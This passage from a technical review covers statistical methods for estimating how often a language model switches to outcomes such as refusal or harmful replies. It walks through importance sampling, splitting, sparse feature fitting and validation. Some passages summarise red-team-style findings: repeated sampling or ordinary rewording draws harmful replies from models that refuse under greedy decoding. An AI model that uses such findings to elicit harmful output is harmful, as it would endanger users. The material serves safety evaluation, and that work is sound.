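$$\mathrm{Corr}(Y-q_t,\; Y-q_u) = \sqrt{\frac{E[q_u(1-q_u)]}{E[q_t(1-q_t)]}}$$

If the average of $q(1-q)$ falls from 0.20 to 0.18 between two checkpoints, the errors have a correlation of 0.95. If it falls to 0.05, the correlation is 0.5. By the design-effect formula, ten labels with pairwise correlations of 0.9 carry about as much information as 1.1 independent labels. Reused labels are still worth including because they let the coordinate be fitted to a wider range of activations, but the bootstrap has to keep each prompt's labels together.

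The reused label is biased if the researcher used the rest of the text to choose the state. Suppose that refusals always take 60 tokens and answers 400, and that a reply at token 30 has a 25% chance of ending in refusal. A researcher who cuts every reply halfway through will select token 30 only in refusals, so the original label there is always "refusal", although fresh continuations would end in refusal only 25% of the time. Cutting at fixed token positions avoids this.

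### Learning from successive predictions

Because the switch probability is a martingale, a researcher can train a coordinate to match its own prediction a few tokens later instead of the final outcome. This is temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning.

This target has lower variance than the final outcome. If the predictions were perfect, its variance would equal the expected fall in $q(1-q)$ over those tokens, which is never larger than the variance of the outcome, $q_t(1-q_t)$. In the "Unfortunately" example, the variance of the next switch probability is 0.12, compared with 0.19 for the final outcome. After a token that doesn't affect the ending, the switch probability stays the same, so the target has no noise.

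The disadvantage is that errors in later predictions spread to earlier ones. In the earlier example, the two kinds of prompt have switch probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. Suppose the chosen features distinguish them at the start of the reply but not later. The coordinate can then only predict 0.4 at the later states. Training on those predictions pushes the early predictions towards 0.4 as well, however much data is used, whereas training on final outcomes would give the correct early values.

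A compromise is to train on a weighted average of the two targets,

$$\lambda Y + (1-\lambda) f_{t+k}$$

where $f_{t+k}$ is the later predicted probability. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an error of 0.1 in the later prediction shifts the target by only 0.05. The training must include some final outcomes in any case, because a coordinate that predicts 0.4 everywhere agrees perfectly with its own later predictions. For the same reason, only fresh outcome counts can test the result.

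### Importance sampling for rare outcomes

These savings don't help much when an outcome almost never occurs. If the outcome has probability $q$, the relative standard error of a plain count over $n$ continuations is $\sqrt{(1-q)/(nq)}$. Getting it down to 10% takes about a million continuations at $q=10^{-4}$ and about $10^{11}$ at $q=10^{-9}$.

Importance sampling, which can reweight counts from another temperature, can also use continuations from a different model, the *proposal*, which produces the outcome more often. Let $r(c)$ be the probability of continuation $c$ under the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by $r(c)$ gives

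$$q = \sum_c p(c)\,Y(c) = \sum_c r(c)\,\frac{p(c)}{r(c)}\,Y(c)$$

so the average of $w(c)Y(c)$ over texts from the proposal estimates $q$ without bias, where $w(c) = p(c)/r(c)$. This holds if the proposal can produce every text that counts towards the outcome. Suppose a refusal has probability $10^{-4}$, and a proposal raises the probability of every refusing text by the same factor, so that half its continuations refuse. Each refusal then has a weight of 0.0002. With 50 refusals in 100 continuations, the estimate is $50 \times 0.0002 / 100 = 10^{-4}$, with a relative error of 10%.

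Real proposals raise some texts much more than others. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, divide the variance into two parts:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat q)}{q^2} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r_E}{r_E} + \frac{\chi^2}{r_E}\right]$$

Here $r_E$ is the probability of the outcome under the proposal, and $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the proposal has raised the probabilities of the texts that end in that outcome. With $r_E = 0.5$ and $\chi^2 = 0$, 100 continuations give the 10% error in the example. Raising $\chi^2$ to 20 increases the error to 64%.

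Because $w(c)$ has one factor per token, the weights also become more uneven with length, as they do when reweighting between temperatures.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, limit this growth by steering the model away from refusal at the start of the reply and then returning to the original model. From then on, each token has the same probability under both models, so the remaining factors are all 1. When the steering ends, the original model must recompute its cache from the tokens, or the steering will continue to affect it. The researchers also mix some of the original model's probabilities into the steered part. They chose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point using a tenth of their queries and kept the same settings for the rest.

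The study tested five open models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. With Llama-3.1-8B, greedy decoding gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests, but drawing 10,000 samples per request at a temperature of 1 produced at least one harmful reply for 74.0% of them. Importance sampling matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This match is a weak test for the rarest outcomes, since a probability of $10^{-4}$ corresponds to a single harmful reply in 10,000 samples.

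Judge errors matter far more when outcomes are this rare. Suppose a judge has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging each safe reply. With 10,000 replies per request, it would flag at least one as harmful for 63% of requests, even if every reply were safe. Importance sampling doesn't remove such errors, because it estimates the probability that the judge assigns the label.

Yang and colleagues instead train the proposal by adjusting the model's weights to favour the outcome while penalizing departures from the original model at every token. Their main test was whether a particular token appears in a short text. They could calculate accurate reference probabilities by adding up the token's next-token probabilities along ordinary texts until it first appeared. For 50-token texts from GPT-2 and events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, their method needed about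 1,100 texts to get within a factor of ten of the truth in 95% of runs, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. Including training, their method used about 950 times less compute than direct sampling.

The savings depend heavily on the event. For three words appearing in a given order, with a probability of about $10^{-4}$, the method used over twice as much compute as direct sampling once training the proposal was included. For an event with a probability of about $10^{-6}$, it used about 1/35 as much. Training also needs a differentiable signal that points towards the outcome, which is easy to construct for a token but harder for a behaviour such as refusal. Each proposal was trained for one event, so training one for each of 2,000 states would take a lot of compute. A single steering setting for all states, as in Angell and colleagues' method, is more practical for a resampling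 study.

A proposal can also miss part of the outcome without any visible sign. If it often samples texts that carry 60% of the outcome's probability $q$ but almost never samples the rest, most runs will give an estimate of about $0.6q$ with a small apparent error. The effective sample size will also seem adequate in those runs, because the texts with very large weights never appeared. Comparing proposals that steer the model in different ways can reveal some of these gaps.

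### Splitting a rare outcome into stages

Splitting keeps the original model and breaks a rare outcome into a sequence of more common steps. Allen, Valeriani and ten Wolde (2009), in *Forward Flux Sampling for rare event simulations*, describe the molecular version. A score $\lambda$ measures progress from A to B, and a series of thresholds divides the way between them. The simulation stores each configuration that reaches a threshold, then starts new trajectories from the stored configurations and records what fraction reach the next threshold before returning to A. The probability of getting all the way is the product of the stage probabilities:

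$$q = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

Each $p_i$ is a simple proportion. If the stages are independent, their relative variances approximately add. For four stages with $p_i = 0.1$ and 1,000 draws in each,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat q)}{q^2} \approx 4 \times \frac{0.9}{1000 \times 0.1} = 0.036$$

so the estimate of $q = 0.0001$ has a relative error of about 19%. Direct sampling would need about 280,000 draws for the same error, compared with 4,000 here.

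This calculation assumes that all stored states at a threshold have the same chance of reaching the next one. Suppose that 10 of every 100 stored prefixes always succeed and the other 90 never do. A thousand continuations from 100 stored prefixes then provide no more information than 100 outcomes, and that stage alone contributes a relative error of 30%. Splitting also requires the switch probability to rise gradually. If a single token with a probability of 0.0001 causes the switch, there are no intermediate states to store.

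The thresholds can be set during sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a version that sets each threshold from the scores of the current samples, discards samples scoring below it and copies the rest. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also uses adaptive stages.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a related method to partly written texts. They generate many texts in parallel, each with a weight, and pause at regular intervals to sort the prefixes into groups. They then resample within each group, copying prefixes at random in proportion to their weights, so that all groups have about the same number of prefixes. Each group's total weight is divided equally among its copies.

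Suppose 10 of 1,000 equally weighted prefixes look promising, so their total weight is 0.01. After resampling, 500 copies of them share that weight, at 0.00002 each, and 500 copies of the other prefixes share the remaining 0.99. If 1% of the promising copies end in the rare outcome, the weights of those five texts add up to an estimate of 0.0001. The estimate is unbiased however the researcher groups the prefixes, but a bad grouping increases its variance instead of reducing it.

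The best grouping would use the switch probability, which is unknown, so Liu and colleagues grouped by the model's activations early in the text and by a classifier's score of the text later on. They tested several versions on a 33-million-parameter story model, with 14,336 samples per run and a toxic outcome with a probability of about $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$.

| Grouping | Samples saved relative to direct sampling |
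|---|---|
| Random | 0.18 times as efficient |
| Classifier score throughout | 0.38 times |
| Final-token activations from layer 3, then score | 1.01 times |
| Average activations from layer 4, then score | 2.16 times |

The best version was therefore about twice as efficient as direct sampling, far below the 70-fold saving in the ideal calculation. The standard deviation of its estimates across runs was still about 1.5 times their mean. The averages over 40 runs came within a few percent of the reference value, but that value is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million samples, so its own relative error is about 28%.

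One experiment on Llama-3.1-8B estimated the probability of harmful replies in three categories, using 1,024 samples per run and averaging five runs. The averages differed from the reference values by 14%, 16% and 26%. Averaging five direct sampling runs of the same size would give typical errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%. The outcomes also weren't very rare, with probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%. This experiment therefore provides little evidence of an advantage over direct sampling.

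Researchers who expect to change the definition of the outcome later have a good reason to prefer splitting. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and relabelled the texts they already had, the weighted-ensemble estimates stayed within about 14% of the reference. Two methods designed to seek out the original outcome, including Angell and colleagues', were about 60% too low at the lowest threshold.

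Splitting could also help fit a coordinate. The prefixes it stores on the way to a rare outcome include states with intermediate switch probabilities, which random texts seldom reach. The fitted coordinate could then serve as the score for another round of splitting.

### Transition path sampling and the hundred-million-fold claim

Dorman and colleagues estimate rare outcomes by collecting texts from a series of altered distributions. Each text has a numerical score $\phi$, such as its reading difficulty, and the altered distribution is

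$$p_\lambda(c) \propto e^{-\lambda\phi(c)}\,p(c)$$

A negative $\lambda$ favours high scores. Each time the original model rewrites the end of a text, the sampler accepts the new version with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{-\lambda(\phi_{\text{new}} - \phi_{\text{old}})}\right)$$

With $\lambda = -0.1$, a rewrite that lowers the score from 2.26 to 0.91 has an 87% chance of being accepted. The researchers gradually increased the bias strength through ten values in each direction. They combined all the samples using the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, a method from chemistry that estimates the constants needed to reweight the samples to the original distribution.

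The experiment used TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters, to generate completions of 100 tokens each. The two scores were a readability index and the log-probability of the completion. For each score, path sampling produced about 8 million completions, and direct sampling produced a comparable number of tokens. The path samples reached much further into the tails of the score distributions.

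The claimed 100-million-fold improvement comes from slides for a talk by Dorman and colleagues. It is the roughly $10^{14}$ direct samples needed to see an event with a probability of $10^{-14}$, divided by the "~$10^6$" samples they used. With the 8 million completions counted in the paper, the ratio would be closer to 10 million. More importantly, the ratio compares the smallest probabilities each method can estimate, not their accuracy for the same amount of computation. The researchers can't check a probability of $10^{-14}$ by direct sampling, and some estimates in the far tail changed by almost 100% when they doubled the number of steps. They conclude that these values are probably of the right order of magnitude.

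Yang and colleagues tried the method on their token events and got no hits for events with probabilities below about $10^{-5}$. Their compute budget was 1.38 times what their own method, which trains on 38,400 texts, uses for one estimate, so it was probably far smaller than the original study's. The result suggests that path sampling needs a lot of compute for such events, but it doesn't show that path sampling can't work.

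The method is hard to apply to switch probabilities mainly because it needs a score that changes gradually. Dorman and colleagues warn that a yes-or-no outcome can't guide the sampler until it happens. They suggest using a correlated quantity instead, such as a count of words associated with unsafe text. Strongly biased chains also tended to get stuck in repetitive passages, which made successive samples nearly identical.

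### Forecasting from a small set of prompts

A developer may want to know how often a rare behaviour will occur across millions of prompts after testing only a few hundred. Running any of these methods on every prompt would take too much compute, so researchers extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in the test set.

Suppose 1% of tested prompts have a harmful-reply probability above $10^{-4}$, and 0.1% have one above $10^{-3}$. If the pattern continues, 0.01% of prompts, or about one in 10,000, will have a probability above $10^{-2}$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives conditions under which the upper tail of a distribution is regular enough for this kind of extrapolation to be reasonable.

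According to Dorman and colleagues, Jones and colleagues showed in 2025 that estimates from a small set of prompts to Claude models could be extrapolated to a much larger set. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates, combined with extreme value theory, accurately predicted average and worst-case harm on unseen queries. They also found that rewording a query in ordinary ways could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. The test set therefore needs to include the varied wording that users will produce, because a forecast from one standard phrasing per request would miss that variation.

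## Fitting a sparse coordinate to the counts and testing it

With the counts in hand, a researcher can fit the switch coordinate. For each state $i$, the data contain $n_i$ continuations, of which $k_i$ refused, and the values $z_{i1}, \dots, z_{id}$ of $d$ candidate features at the last token of the prefix. The simplest coordinate is a weighted sum of features that gives the log-odds of refusal:

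$$f_i = b + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j z_{ij}, \qquad \hat q_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f_i}}$$

The coordinate is sparse if most of the weights $w_j$ are zero, which leaves few enough terms for a person to examine each one.

### Where the candidate features come from

Most candidate features come from sparse autoencoders. In the basic version, which *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) summarizes, an encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer vector $z$ of non-negative feature values, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat x = b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}z$. Training minimizes

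$$\|x-\hat x\|_2^2 + \eta \|z\|_1$$

The second term is a constant $\eta$ times the sum of the feature values, and it pushes most of these values to zero for any given token. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in the residual stream. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

The reconstruction loses some information. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) found that in robot-control models, average feature values helped predict whether a run would succeed but did not preserve everything in the original activations.

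### The penalized likelihood

A single autoencoder can supply 16,384 features, which may be more than the number of states. With so many weights to adjust, an unrestricted sum could match almost any set of counts, including their noise. The fit therefore maximizes the binomial likelihood minus a penalty on the weights. Taking the logarithm of the binomial probability and dropping the part that doesn't depend on the weights gives

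$$\ell(b,w) = \sum_i \left[k_i f_i - n_i \ln(1+e^{f_i})\right]$$

and the researcher minimizes

$$-\ell(b,w) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

This is an L1 penalty with strength $\lambda$, and it does not apply to the intercept $b$. Each feature is usually divided by its standard deviation before fitting, because features on a larger scale need smaller weights and would otherwise be penalized less.

The slope of the log-likelihood shows why most weights become exactly zero:

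$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = \sum_i z_{ij}\,(k_i - n_i \hat q_i)$$

For a feature that is either on (1) or off (0), the excess is the number of refusals observed in the states where the feature is on, minus the number the coordinate predicts there. A feature's weight stays at zero unless this excess is larger than $\lambda$ in either direction. With a penalty on the squared weights, even a tiny excess would give the feature some weight, because the slope of that penalty is zero at a weight of zero.

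### A worked example

Suppose there are three on-off features. The first is on when the request is dangerous, the second when the reply has expressed reluctance, and the third when the text is inside a numbered list. The researcher draws 16 continuations from each of six states.

| State | Danger | Reluctance | List | Refusals in 16 | Predicted with λ = 2 | Predicted after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
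| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

Without a penalty, the weights are 1.95 for danger, 1.95 for reluctance and 0.21 for lists. With $\lambda = 2$, they are 1.10, 1.10 and 0. The list feature is on in states C and E, which produced 17 refusals. The other two features already predict 16, and the excess of 1 is less than $\lambda$, so the list feature gets no weight. The danger feature is on in B, C and F, where the model refused 30 times. Its weight grows until the coordinate predicts 28 refusals in those states, leaving an excess of exactly $\lambda$.

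The penalty has also shrunk the two useful weights, so the predictions for A and F are too close to 0.5. A common remedy is to use the penalty only to choose features, then refit the chosen ones without it. This restores weights of 1.95. With real data, the refit should use different prompts, because features chosen from thousands of candidates tend to look stronger in the data used to choose them than they really are.

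A threshold of 2 is also lenient, because in a design like this one, counting noise alone would give a useless list feature an excess larger than 2 about a third of the time. Among 16,384 useless and independent features, the largest excess would typically be about four standard deviations above zero. Researchers usually set $\lambda$ by cross-validation, fitting the coordinate on some prompts and keeping the value whose fit best predicts the counts on others.

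### Why the fit uses counts and not log-odds

Noise in the counts doesn't bias this likelihood. The expected value of $k_i$ is $n_i q_i$ however small $n_i$ is, so at the true weights every expected excess is zero. If the formula is right, the unpenalized estimates approach the true weights as the number of states grows, even with one continuation per state.

An ordinary linear regression on the log-odds of each fraction, $\ln\frac{k}{n-k}$, cannot use states with 0 or 16 refusals in 16 continuations, because their log-odds are minus or plus infinity. Discarding those states would select on the outcome and flatten the coordinate. Adding half a refusal and half a non-refusal to each state makes the values finite but leaves them biased, because the logarithm is curved. At a state with $q = 0.05$, the true log-odds are −2.94, but the adjusted values average −2.72 with 16 continuations and −1.45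 with two. A regression on states with two continuations each would then give weights about half as large as they should be.

Regression on the raw fractions avoids the logarithm. *Data-driven path collective variables* (France-Lanord, Vroylandt and colleagues, 2023) fits committor fractions this way, and *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) does the same with a language model's success rates. The noise averages out here too, since $k/n$ is unbiased. But squared error hardly distinguishes a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.001, although their log-odds differ by 2.3, and a linear formula can predict values below 0 or above 1. France-Lanord and colleagues note that accurate fractions take hundreds to thousands of short simulations per configuration, and even more when the committor is close to 0 or 1. The binomial fit doesn't need that many simulations per configuration.

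### What this likelihood revealed about molecules

Chemists have used the same likelihood for two decades. *All Paths All at Once* (2026) traces it to Peters and Trout's likelihood maximization and notes that Jung and colleagues' AIMMD method uses it in the same form. Peters and Trout compared short formulas built from physical variables. According to *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (2026), such formulas are easy to interpret, but the list of candidate variables limits their accuracy. The same applies to formulas built from autoencoder features.

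Jung and colleagues depended less on the initial choice because they gave a neural network many inputs and built the short formula only from the most important ones. For lithium and chloride ions in water, the most important of the 220 water variables measured how unevenly oxygen atoms surround the lithium ion at a distance of 0.25 nanometres. The innermost water molecules must move aside before the chloride ion can move in. They trained the network on a single ion pair, but it correctly predicted committors for 724 configurations from a concentrated salt solution.

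They also studied two protein helices that pair up inside a cell membrane. The method collected nearly 4,000 separations in 20 days, and its network made accurate predictions for 548 new configurations. A formula with two contacts between the helices reproduced the network's committor. Plotting the paths against those contacts showed two competing routes, one starting at the top of the helices and the other at the bottom. They had not expected the formula to work without information about the surrounding lipids.

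The retinal study by Töpfer and colleagues shows how much a short formula can miss. The molecule turns around one double bond, and four angles, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_4$, measure that turn using different neighbouring atoms. After training a network on many such measurements, the researchers replaced each one in turn with random numbers. Only these four angles made the predictions noticeably worse. The search for formulas produced three main candidates for the log-odds:

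| Angles used | Formula | Path it implies |
|---|---|---|
| One | $6.22\cos\theta_4$ | Straight |
| Two | $-5.76(\cos\theta_1+\cos\theta_2)$ | Straight |
| Four | $(-1.51\cos\theta_1+\cos\theta_2-\cos\theta_3)(\cos\theta_4+4.63)$ | S-shaped, as in the simulations |

In the simulations, the angle $\theta_1$, defined by heavy atoms, turns first. Then $\theta_2$, which involves a hydrogen atom, turns quickly near the transition state, and $\theta_1$ completes the move. All three formulas locate the transition state well, but only the longest one reproduces this order of events. It reduced the loss by just 8% compared with the two-angle formula, so a researcher who stopped adding terms when the loss levelled off could have missed the mechanism. It also multiplies variables, which a weighted sum can do only if the candidates include products of features.

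Two other angles describe how the atoms bend out of the plane during the reaction, but neither was important to the network. They take the same values before, during and after the transition, so they provide little information about progress. A feature that is absent from a switch coordinate may therefore still play a part in the switch.

### A probe trained on resampled outcomes

Zur and colleagues trained a dense version of such a coordinate, a linear probe that used all of Llama's activations in one layer. At each token of a base path, the probe predicted the resampled distribution of final answers. They tested it on ten multiple-choice maths questions and measured its error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the resampled distribution.

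| Predictor | Error on held-out tokens |
|---|---|
| Llama's own activations, layer 8 | 0.11 |
| Gemma's activations on the same text, layer 8 | 0.19 |
| Always the majority answer | 0.85 |
| All answers equally likely | 1.53 |

Gemma is a separate model and contains no record of Llama's computation, so its good result suggests that the text alone provides most of the information. The remaining gap suggests that Llama's activations add some, but part of the gap could come from Gemma being smaller (2 billion parameters compared with 3 billion) and representing the text less well.

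The held-out tokens came from the same texts as the training tokens. *Forking Fast* (2026) finds that the outcome distribution stays nearly constant along a text except at a few forking points. Most held-out tokens therefore have a close neighbour in the training data with almost the same distribution. Copying that neighbour's distribution might work well without capturing what determines the answer, and the majority baseline doesn't test this. The experiment shows that activations can predict outcomes at held-out tokens within a known text, but it doesn't show that the same weights would predict outcomes on a question outside the original ten.

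### Holding out prompts and comparing simpler predictors

The test must not use states from any prompt that contributed states to the fit. Rewordings of the same request should stay on the same side of the split, as should prompts made from the same template. Holding out an entire dataset is even stricter.

Levy and colleagues trained a copy of OLMo-3-7B-Think to forecast repeated answers from one finished run, without further sampling. Across three datasets, the rank correlation between its predictions and the observed frequencies was 0.57. When they trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third, the correlations were only 0.24, 0.005 and 0.12. Brief training on the third dataset raised them to 0.54, 0.44 and 0.19.

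A coordinate can also succeed on new prompts just by recognizing which ones the model tends to refuse. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in software that predicts whether an AI agent will fail. Studies of such predictors usually report the AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, with 0.5 being chance. In one example, an agent solved one programming task nine times in ten and another once in ten. A predictor that assigns each task its failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, but 0.5 within either task, because it gives every run of a task the same score.

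On 80,036 runs by three Llama models, a predictor of this kind reached 0.945 overall and 0.500 within tasks. Linear probes trained on the activations of two other open models, each of which had attempted 500 tasks ten times, averaged 0.509 and 0.513 within tasks after one to ten turns. The activations encoded the length of the run and the code repository almost perfectly, but they gave the probes little information about how the current run would end. Predictors based on the agents' visible behaviour did better later in the run, reaching 0.60 within tasks after ten turns for the Llama models.

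*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. A reconstruction of a published probe had an AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens, but 0.496 on comparisons between attempts at the same problem.

A low score within tasks could mean that the probe is missing information, or that every run of a task still has about the same chance of failing, which leaves little to find. Suppose that five turns into a task, half the runs have a failure probability of 0.3 and the other half 0.5. Even a perfect coordinate would have an AUROC of only 0.60 within that task, because single outcomes are noisy. Resampling can separate the two explanations by measuring how much the failure probability differs between runs.

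To test a switch coordinate, the researcher resamples several states from each held-out prompt, preferably at the same token position in different base paths. The researcher then subtracts each prompt's average from both the predicted and the observed probabilities, and regresses the observed differences on the predicted ones. The slope should be 1. Counting noise makes the estimated slope less precise but doesn't bias it. A predictor that only distinguishes between prompts gives the same probability to every state from a prompt, so it has no predicted differences to regress on.

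The coordinate should also be compared with predictors that use less information. A prompt-only predictor can use the same binomial fit on activations from before the reply begins. A text-only predictor uses the words of the prefix but no activations. In Levy and colleagues' study, a version given only the prompt reached a rank correlation of 0.35, much lower than the version that also had the finished run. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), a hidden-state probe predicted whether a maths solution was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. Eleven simple text features, such as sentence length and signs of backtracking, gave 0.78 for one model and 0.77 for the other.

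### Checking calibration

A calibrated coordinate predicts 0.3 for states where an average of 30% of fresh continuations refuse. One check is to sort the test states into bands by predicted probability and compare each band's average with its observed share. Another is to fit two numbers to the test counts, again by the binomial likelihood:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \alpha + \beta f$$

A well-calibrated coordinate has $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. If $\beta$ is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, which is typical of overfitting. If $\beta$ is above 1, they are not extreme enough, which is the effect of an L1 penalty. In the worked example, the penalized coordinate would have a $\beta$ of about 1.8 on fresh data that matched the observed shares.

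Calibration alone is a weak test. A formula that predicts 0.25 for every state is perfectly calibrated if the overall refusal rate is 0.25.

### Resampling states predicted at 0.5

A coordinate can also pass the calibration check while giving the same prediction to states with different switch probabilities. In the earlier example, two kinds of prompt had switch probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, but both received a prediction of 0.4. Chemists test for this problem by running many new simulations from each of several configurations with a predicted committor of 0.5, then plotting the distribution of the fractions that reach the product state. A good reaction coordinate gives one narrow peak at 0.5.

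For text, the researcher selects prefixes with predictions close to 0.5 from new prompts, draws perhaps 50 continuations from each prefix, and calculates the variance of the observed shares. Subtracting the average counting noise, which is $\hat q(1-\hat q)/(n-1)$ for each state as before, leaves the variance of the switch probabilities.

If every state had a probability of 0.5, sampling alone would still give the shares a standard deviation of 0.07. If the observed standard deviation were 0.15 around a mean of 0.5, subtracting the sampling variance would leave a standard deviation of about 0.13. Comparing this with the spread among states chosen without the coordinate shows how much of the variation the coordinate explains.

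The states must be selected by their predictions, because selecting them by earlier counts would cause regression to the mean. The test is also worth repeating at predictions of 0.1 and 0.9, because retinal's one- and two-angle formulas agreed with the network where the committor was 0.5 but departed from it elsewhere. Töpfer and colleagues also checked the network itself at values other than 0.5, using 200 two-way shots per structure.

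### Intervening on the chosen features

A feature could pass all of these tests merely because it accompanies refusals. For example, a feature that detects the words "I'm sorry" may predict refusals very well without affecting what the model generates next. To test for an effect, a researcher can steer along the feature's decoder direction and compare the resampled outcomes with those from the unaltered state.

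In the worked example, the coordinate predicts that turning on the danger feature at state A should raise the log-odds of refusal by 1.95, and so the probability from 0.125 to 0.5. With 100 continuations with the intervention and 100 without, the difference in refusal rates would have a standard error of about 0.06, so a change this large would be easy to detect. If the probability stayed near 0.125, the feature would be a marker of refusal and not a cause, at least at that position. The intervention should keep the feature within its natural range, and random features altered by the same amount should serve as controls.

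A successful intervention doesn't show that the fit chose the only relevant features. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* examined eleven categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, from safety refusals to replies that a request is incomplete. For each category, it ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by how much more often they were active before refusals than before compliant replies. In each of the three layers studied, 421 to 591 features ranked in the top 1,000 for all eleven categories. Steering along any of the eleven directions had a similar effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. Steering with random features had much weaker effects.

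The study didn't fit an L1 model, but such overlap would make the set of selected features unstable. Suppose two features always have the same value. Weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 then give the same predictions and the same penalty, so the choice among them is arbitrary. If the features differ slightly, a small change in the sample can decide which one stays. Similarly, replacing $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ with $\theta_3$ and $\theta_4$ in the two-angle retinal formula raised the loss by only 0.1%.

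Repeating the fit on bootstrap samples of prompts would reveal whether the choice of features is unstable. If one feature appears in 55 of 100 fits, a similar one appears in the other 45, and the predictions barely change, the researcher has evidence for the pair but not for either feature alone. It is then more accurate to report the pair and its combined weight, and better to intervene on the two features together as well as separately.

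### Whether anyone has run the whole chain

No published study appears to have fitted a sparse switch coordinate to resampled outcome counts from a language model and then tested it, though researchers have done most of the steps separately. Zur and colleagues predicted resampled distributions, but with dense activations and without new prompts. Levy and colleagues fine-tuned a network with billions of parameters to predict reruns from the prompt, not continuations from an intermediate state. The refusal study steered with sparse features but chose them by how often they were active, not by fitting switch probabilities.

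Subhnil and colleagues came closest to this in October 2026. They studied wrong solutions to hard maths problems by two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They drew 8 or 16 continuations at intervals along most of these solutions. They used the share of correct answers to separate problems the model could hardly ever solve from ones where a promising attempt became unrecoverable partway. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups using the activations of a transcoder, a sparse approximation of part of a layer. On held-out problems, its AUROC exceeded that of the best baseline without hidden states by 0.055 for the larger model and 0.049 for the smaller one. The same classifier did worse on dense activations.

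That classifier needs a finished wrong solution and returns a category for the problem, not the switch probability of a state. Its input is 40 to 64 times as wide as the model's hidden states, so it is far from a short formula. The researchers also trained dense probes directly on the shares of correct continuations. For the larger model, a rule based only on the solution's length was better than one of these probes at locating the step where a solution became unrecoverable.
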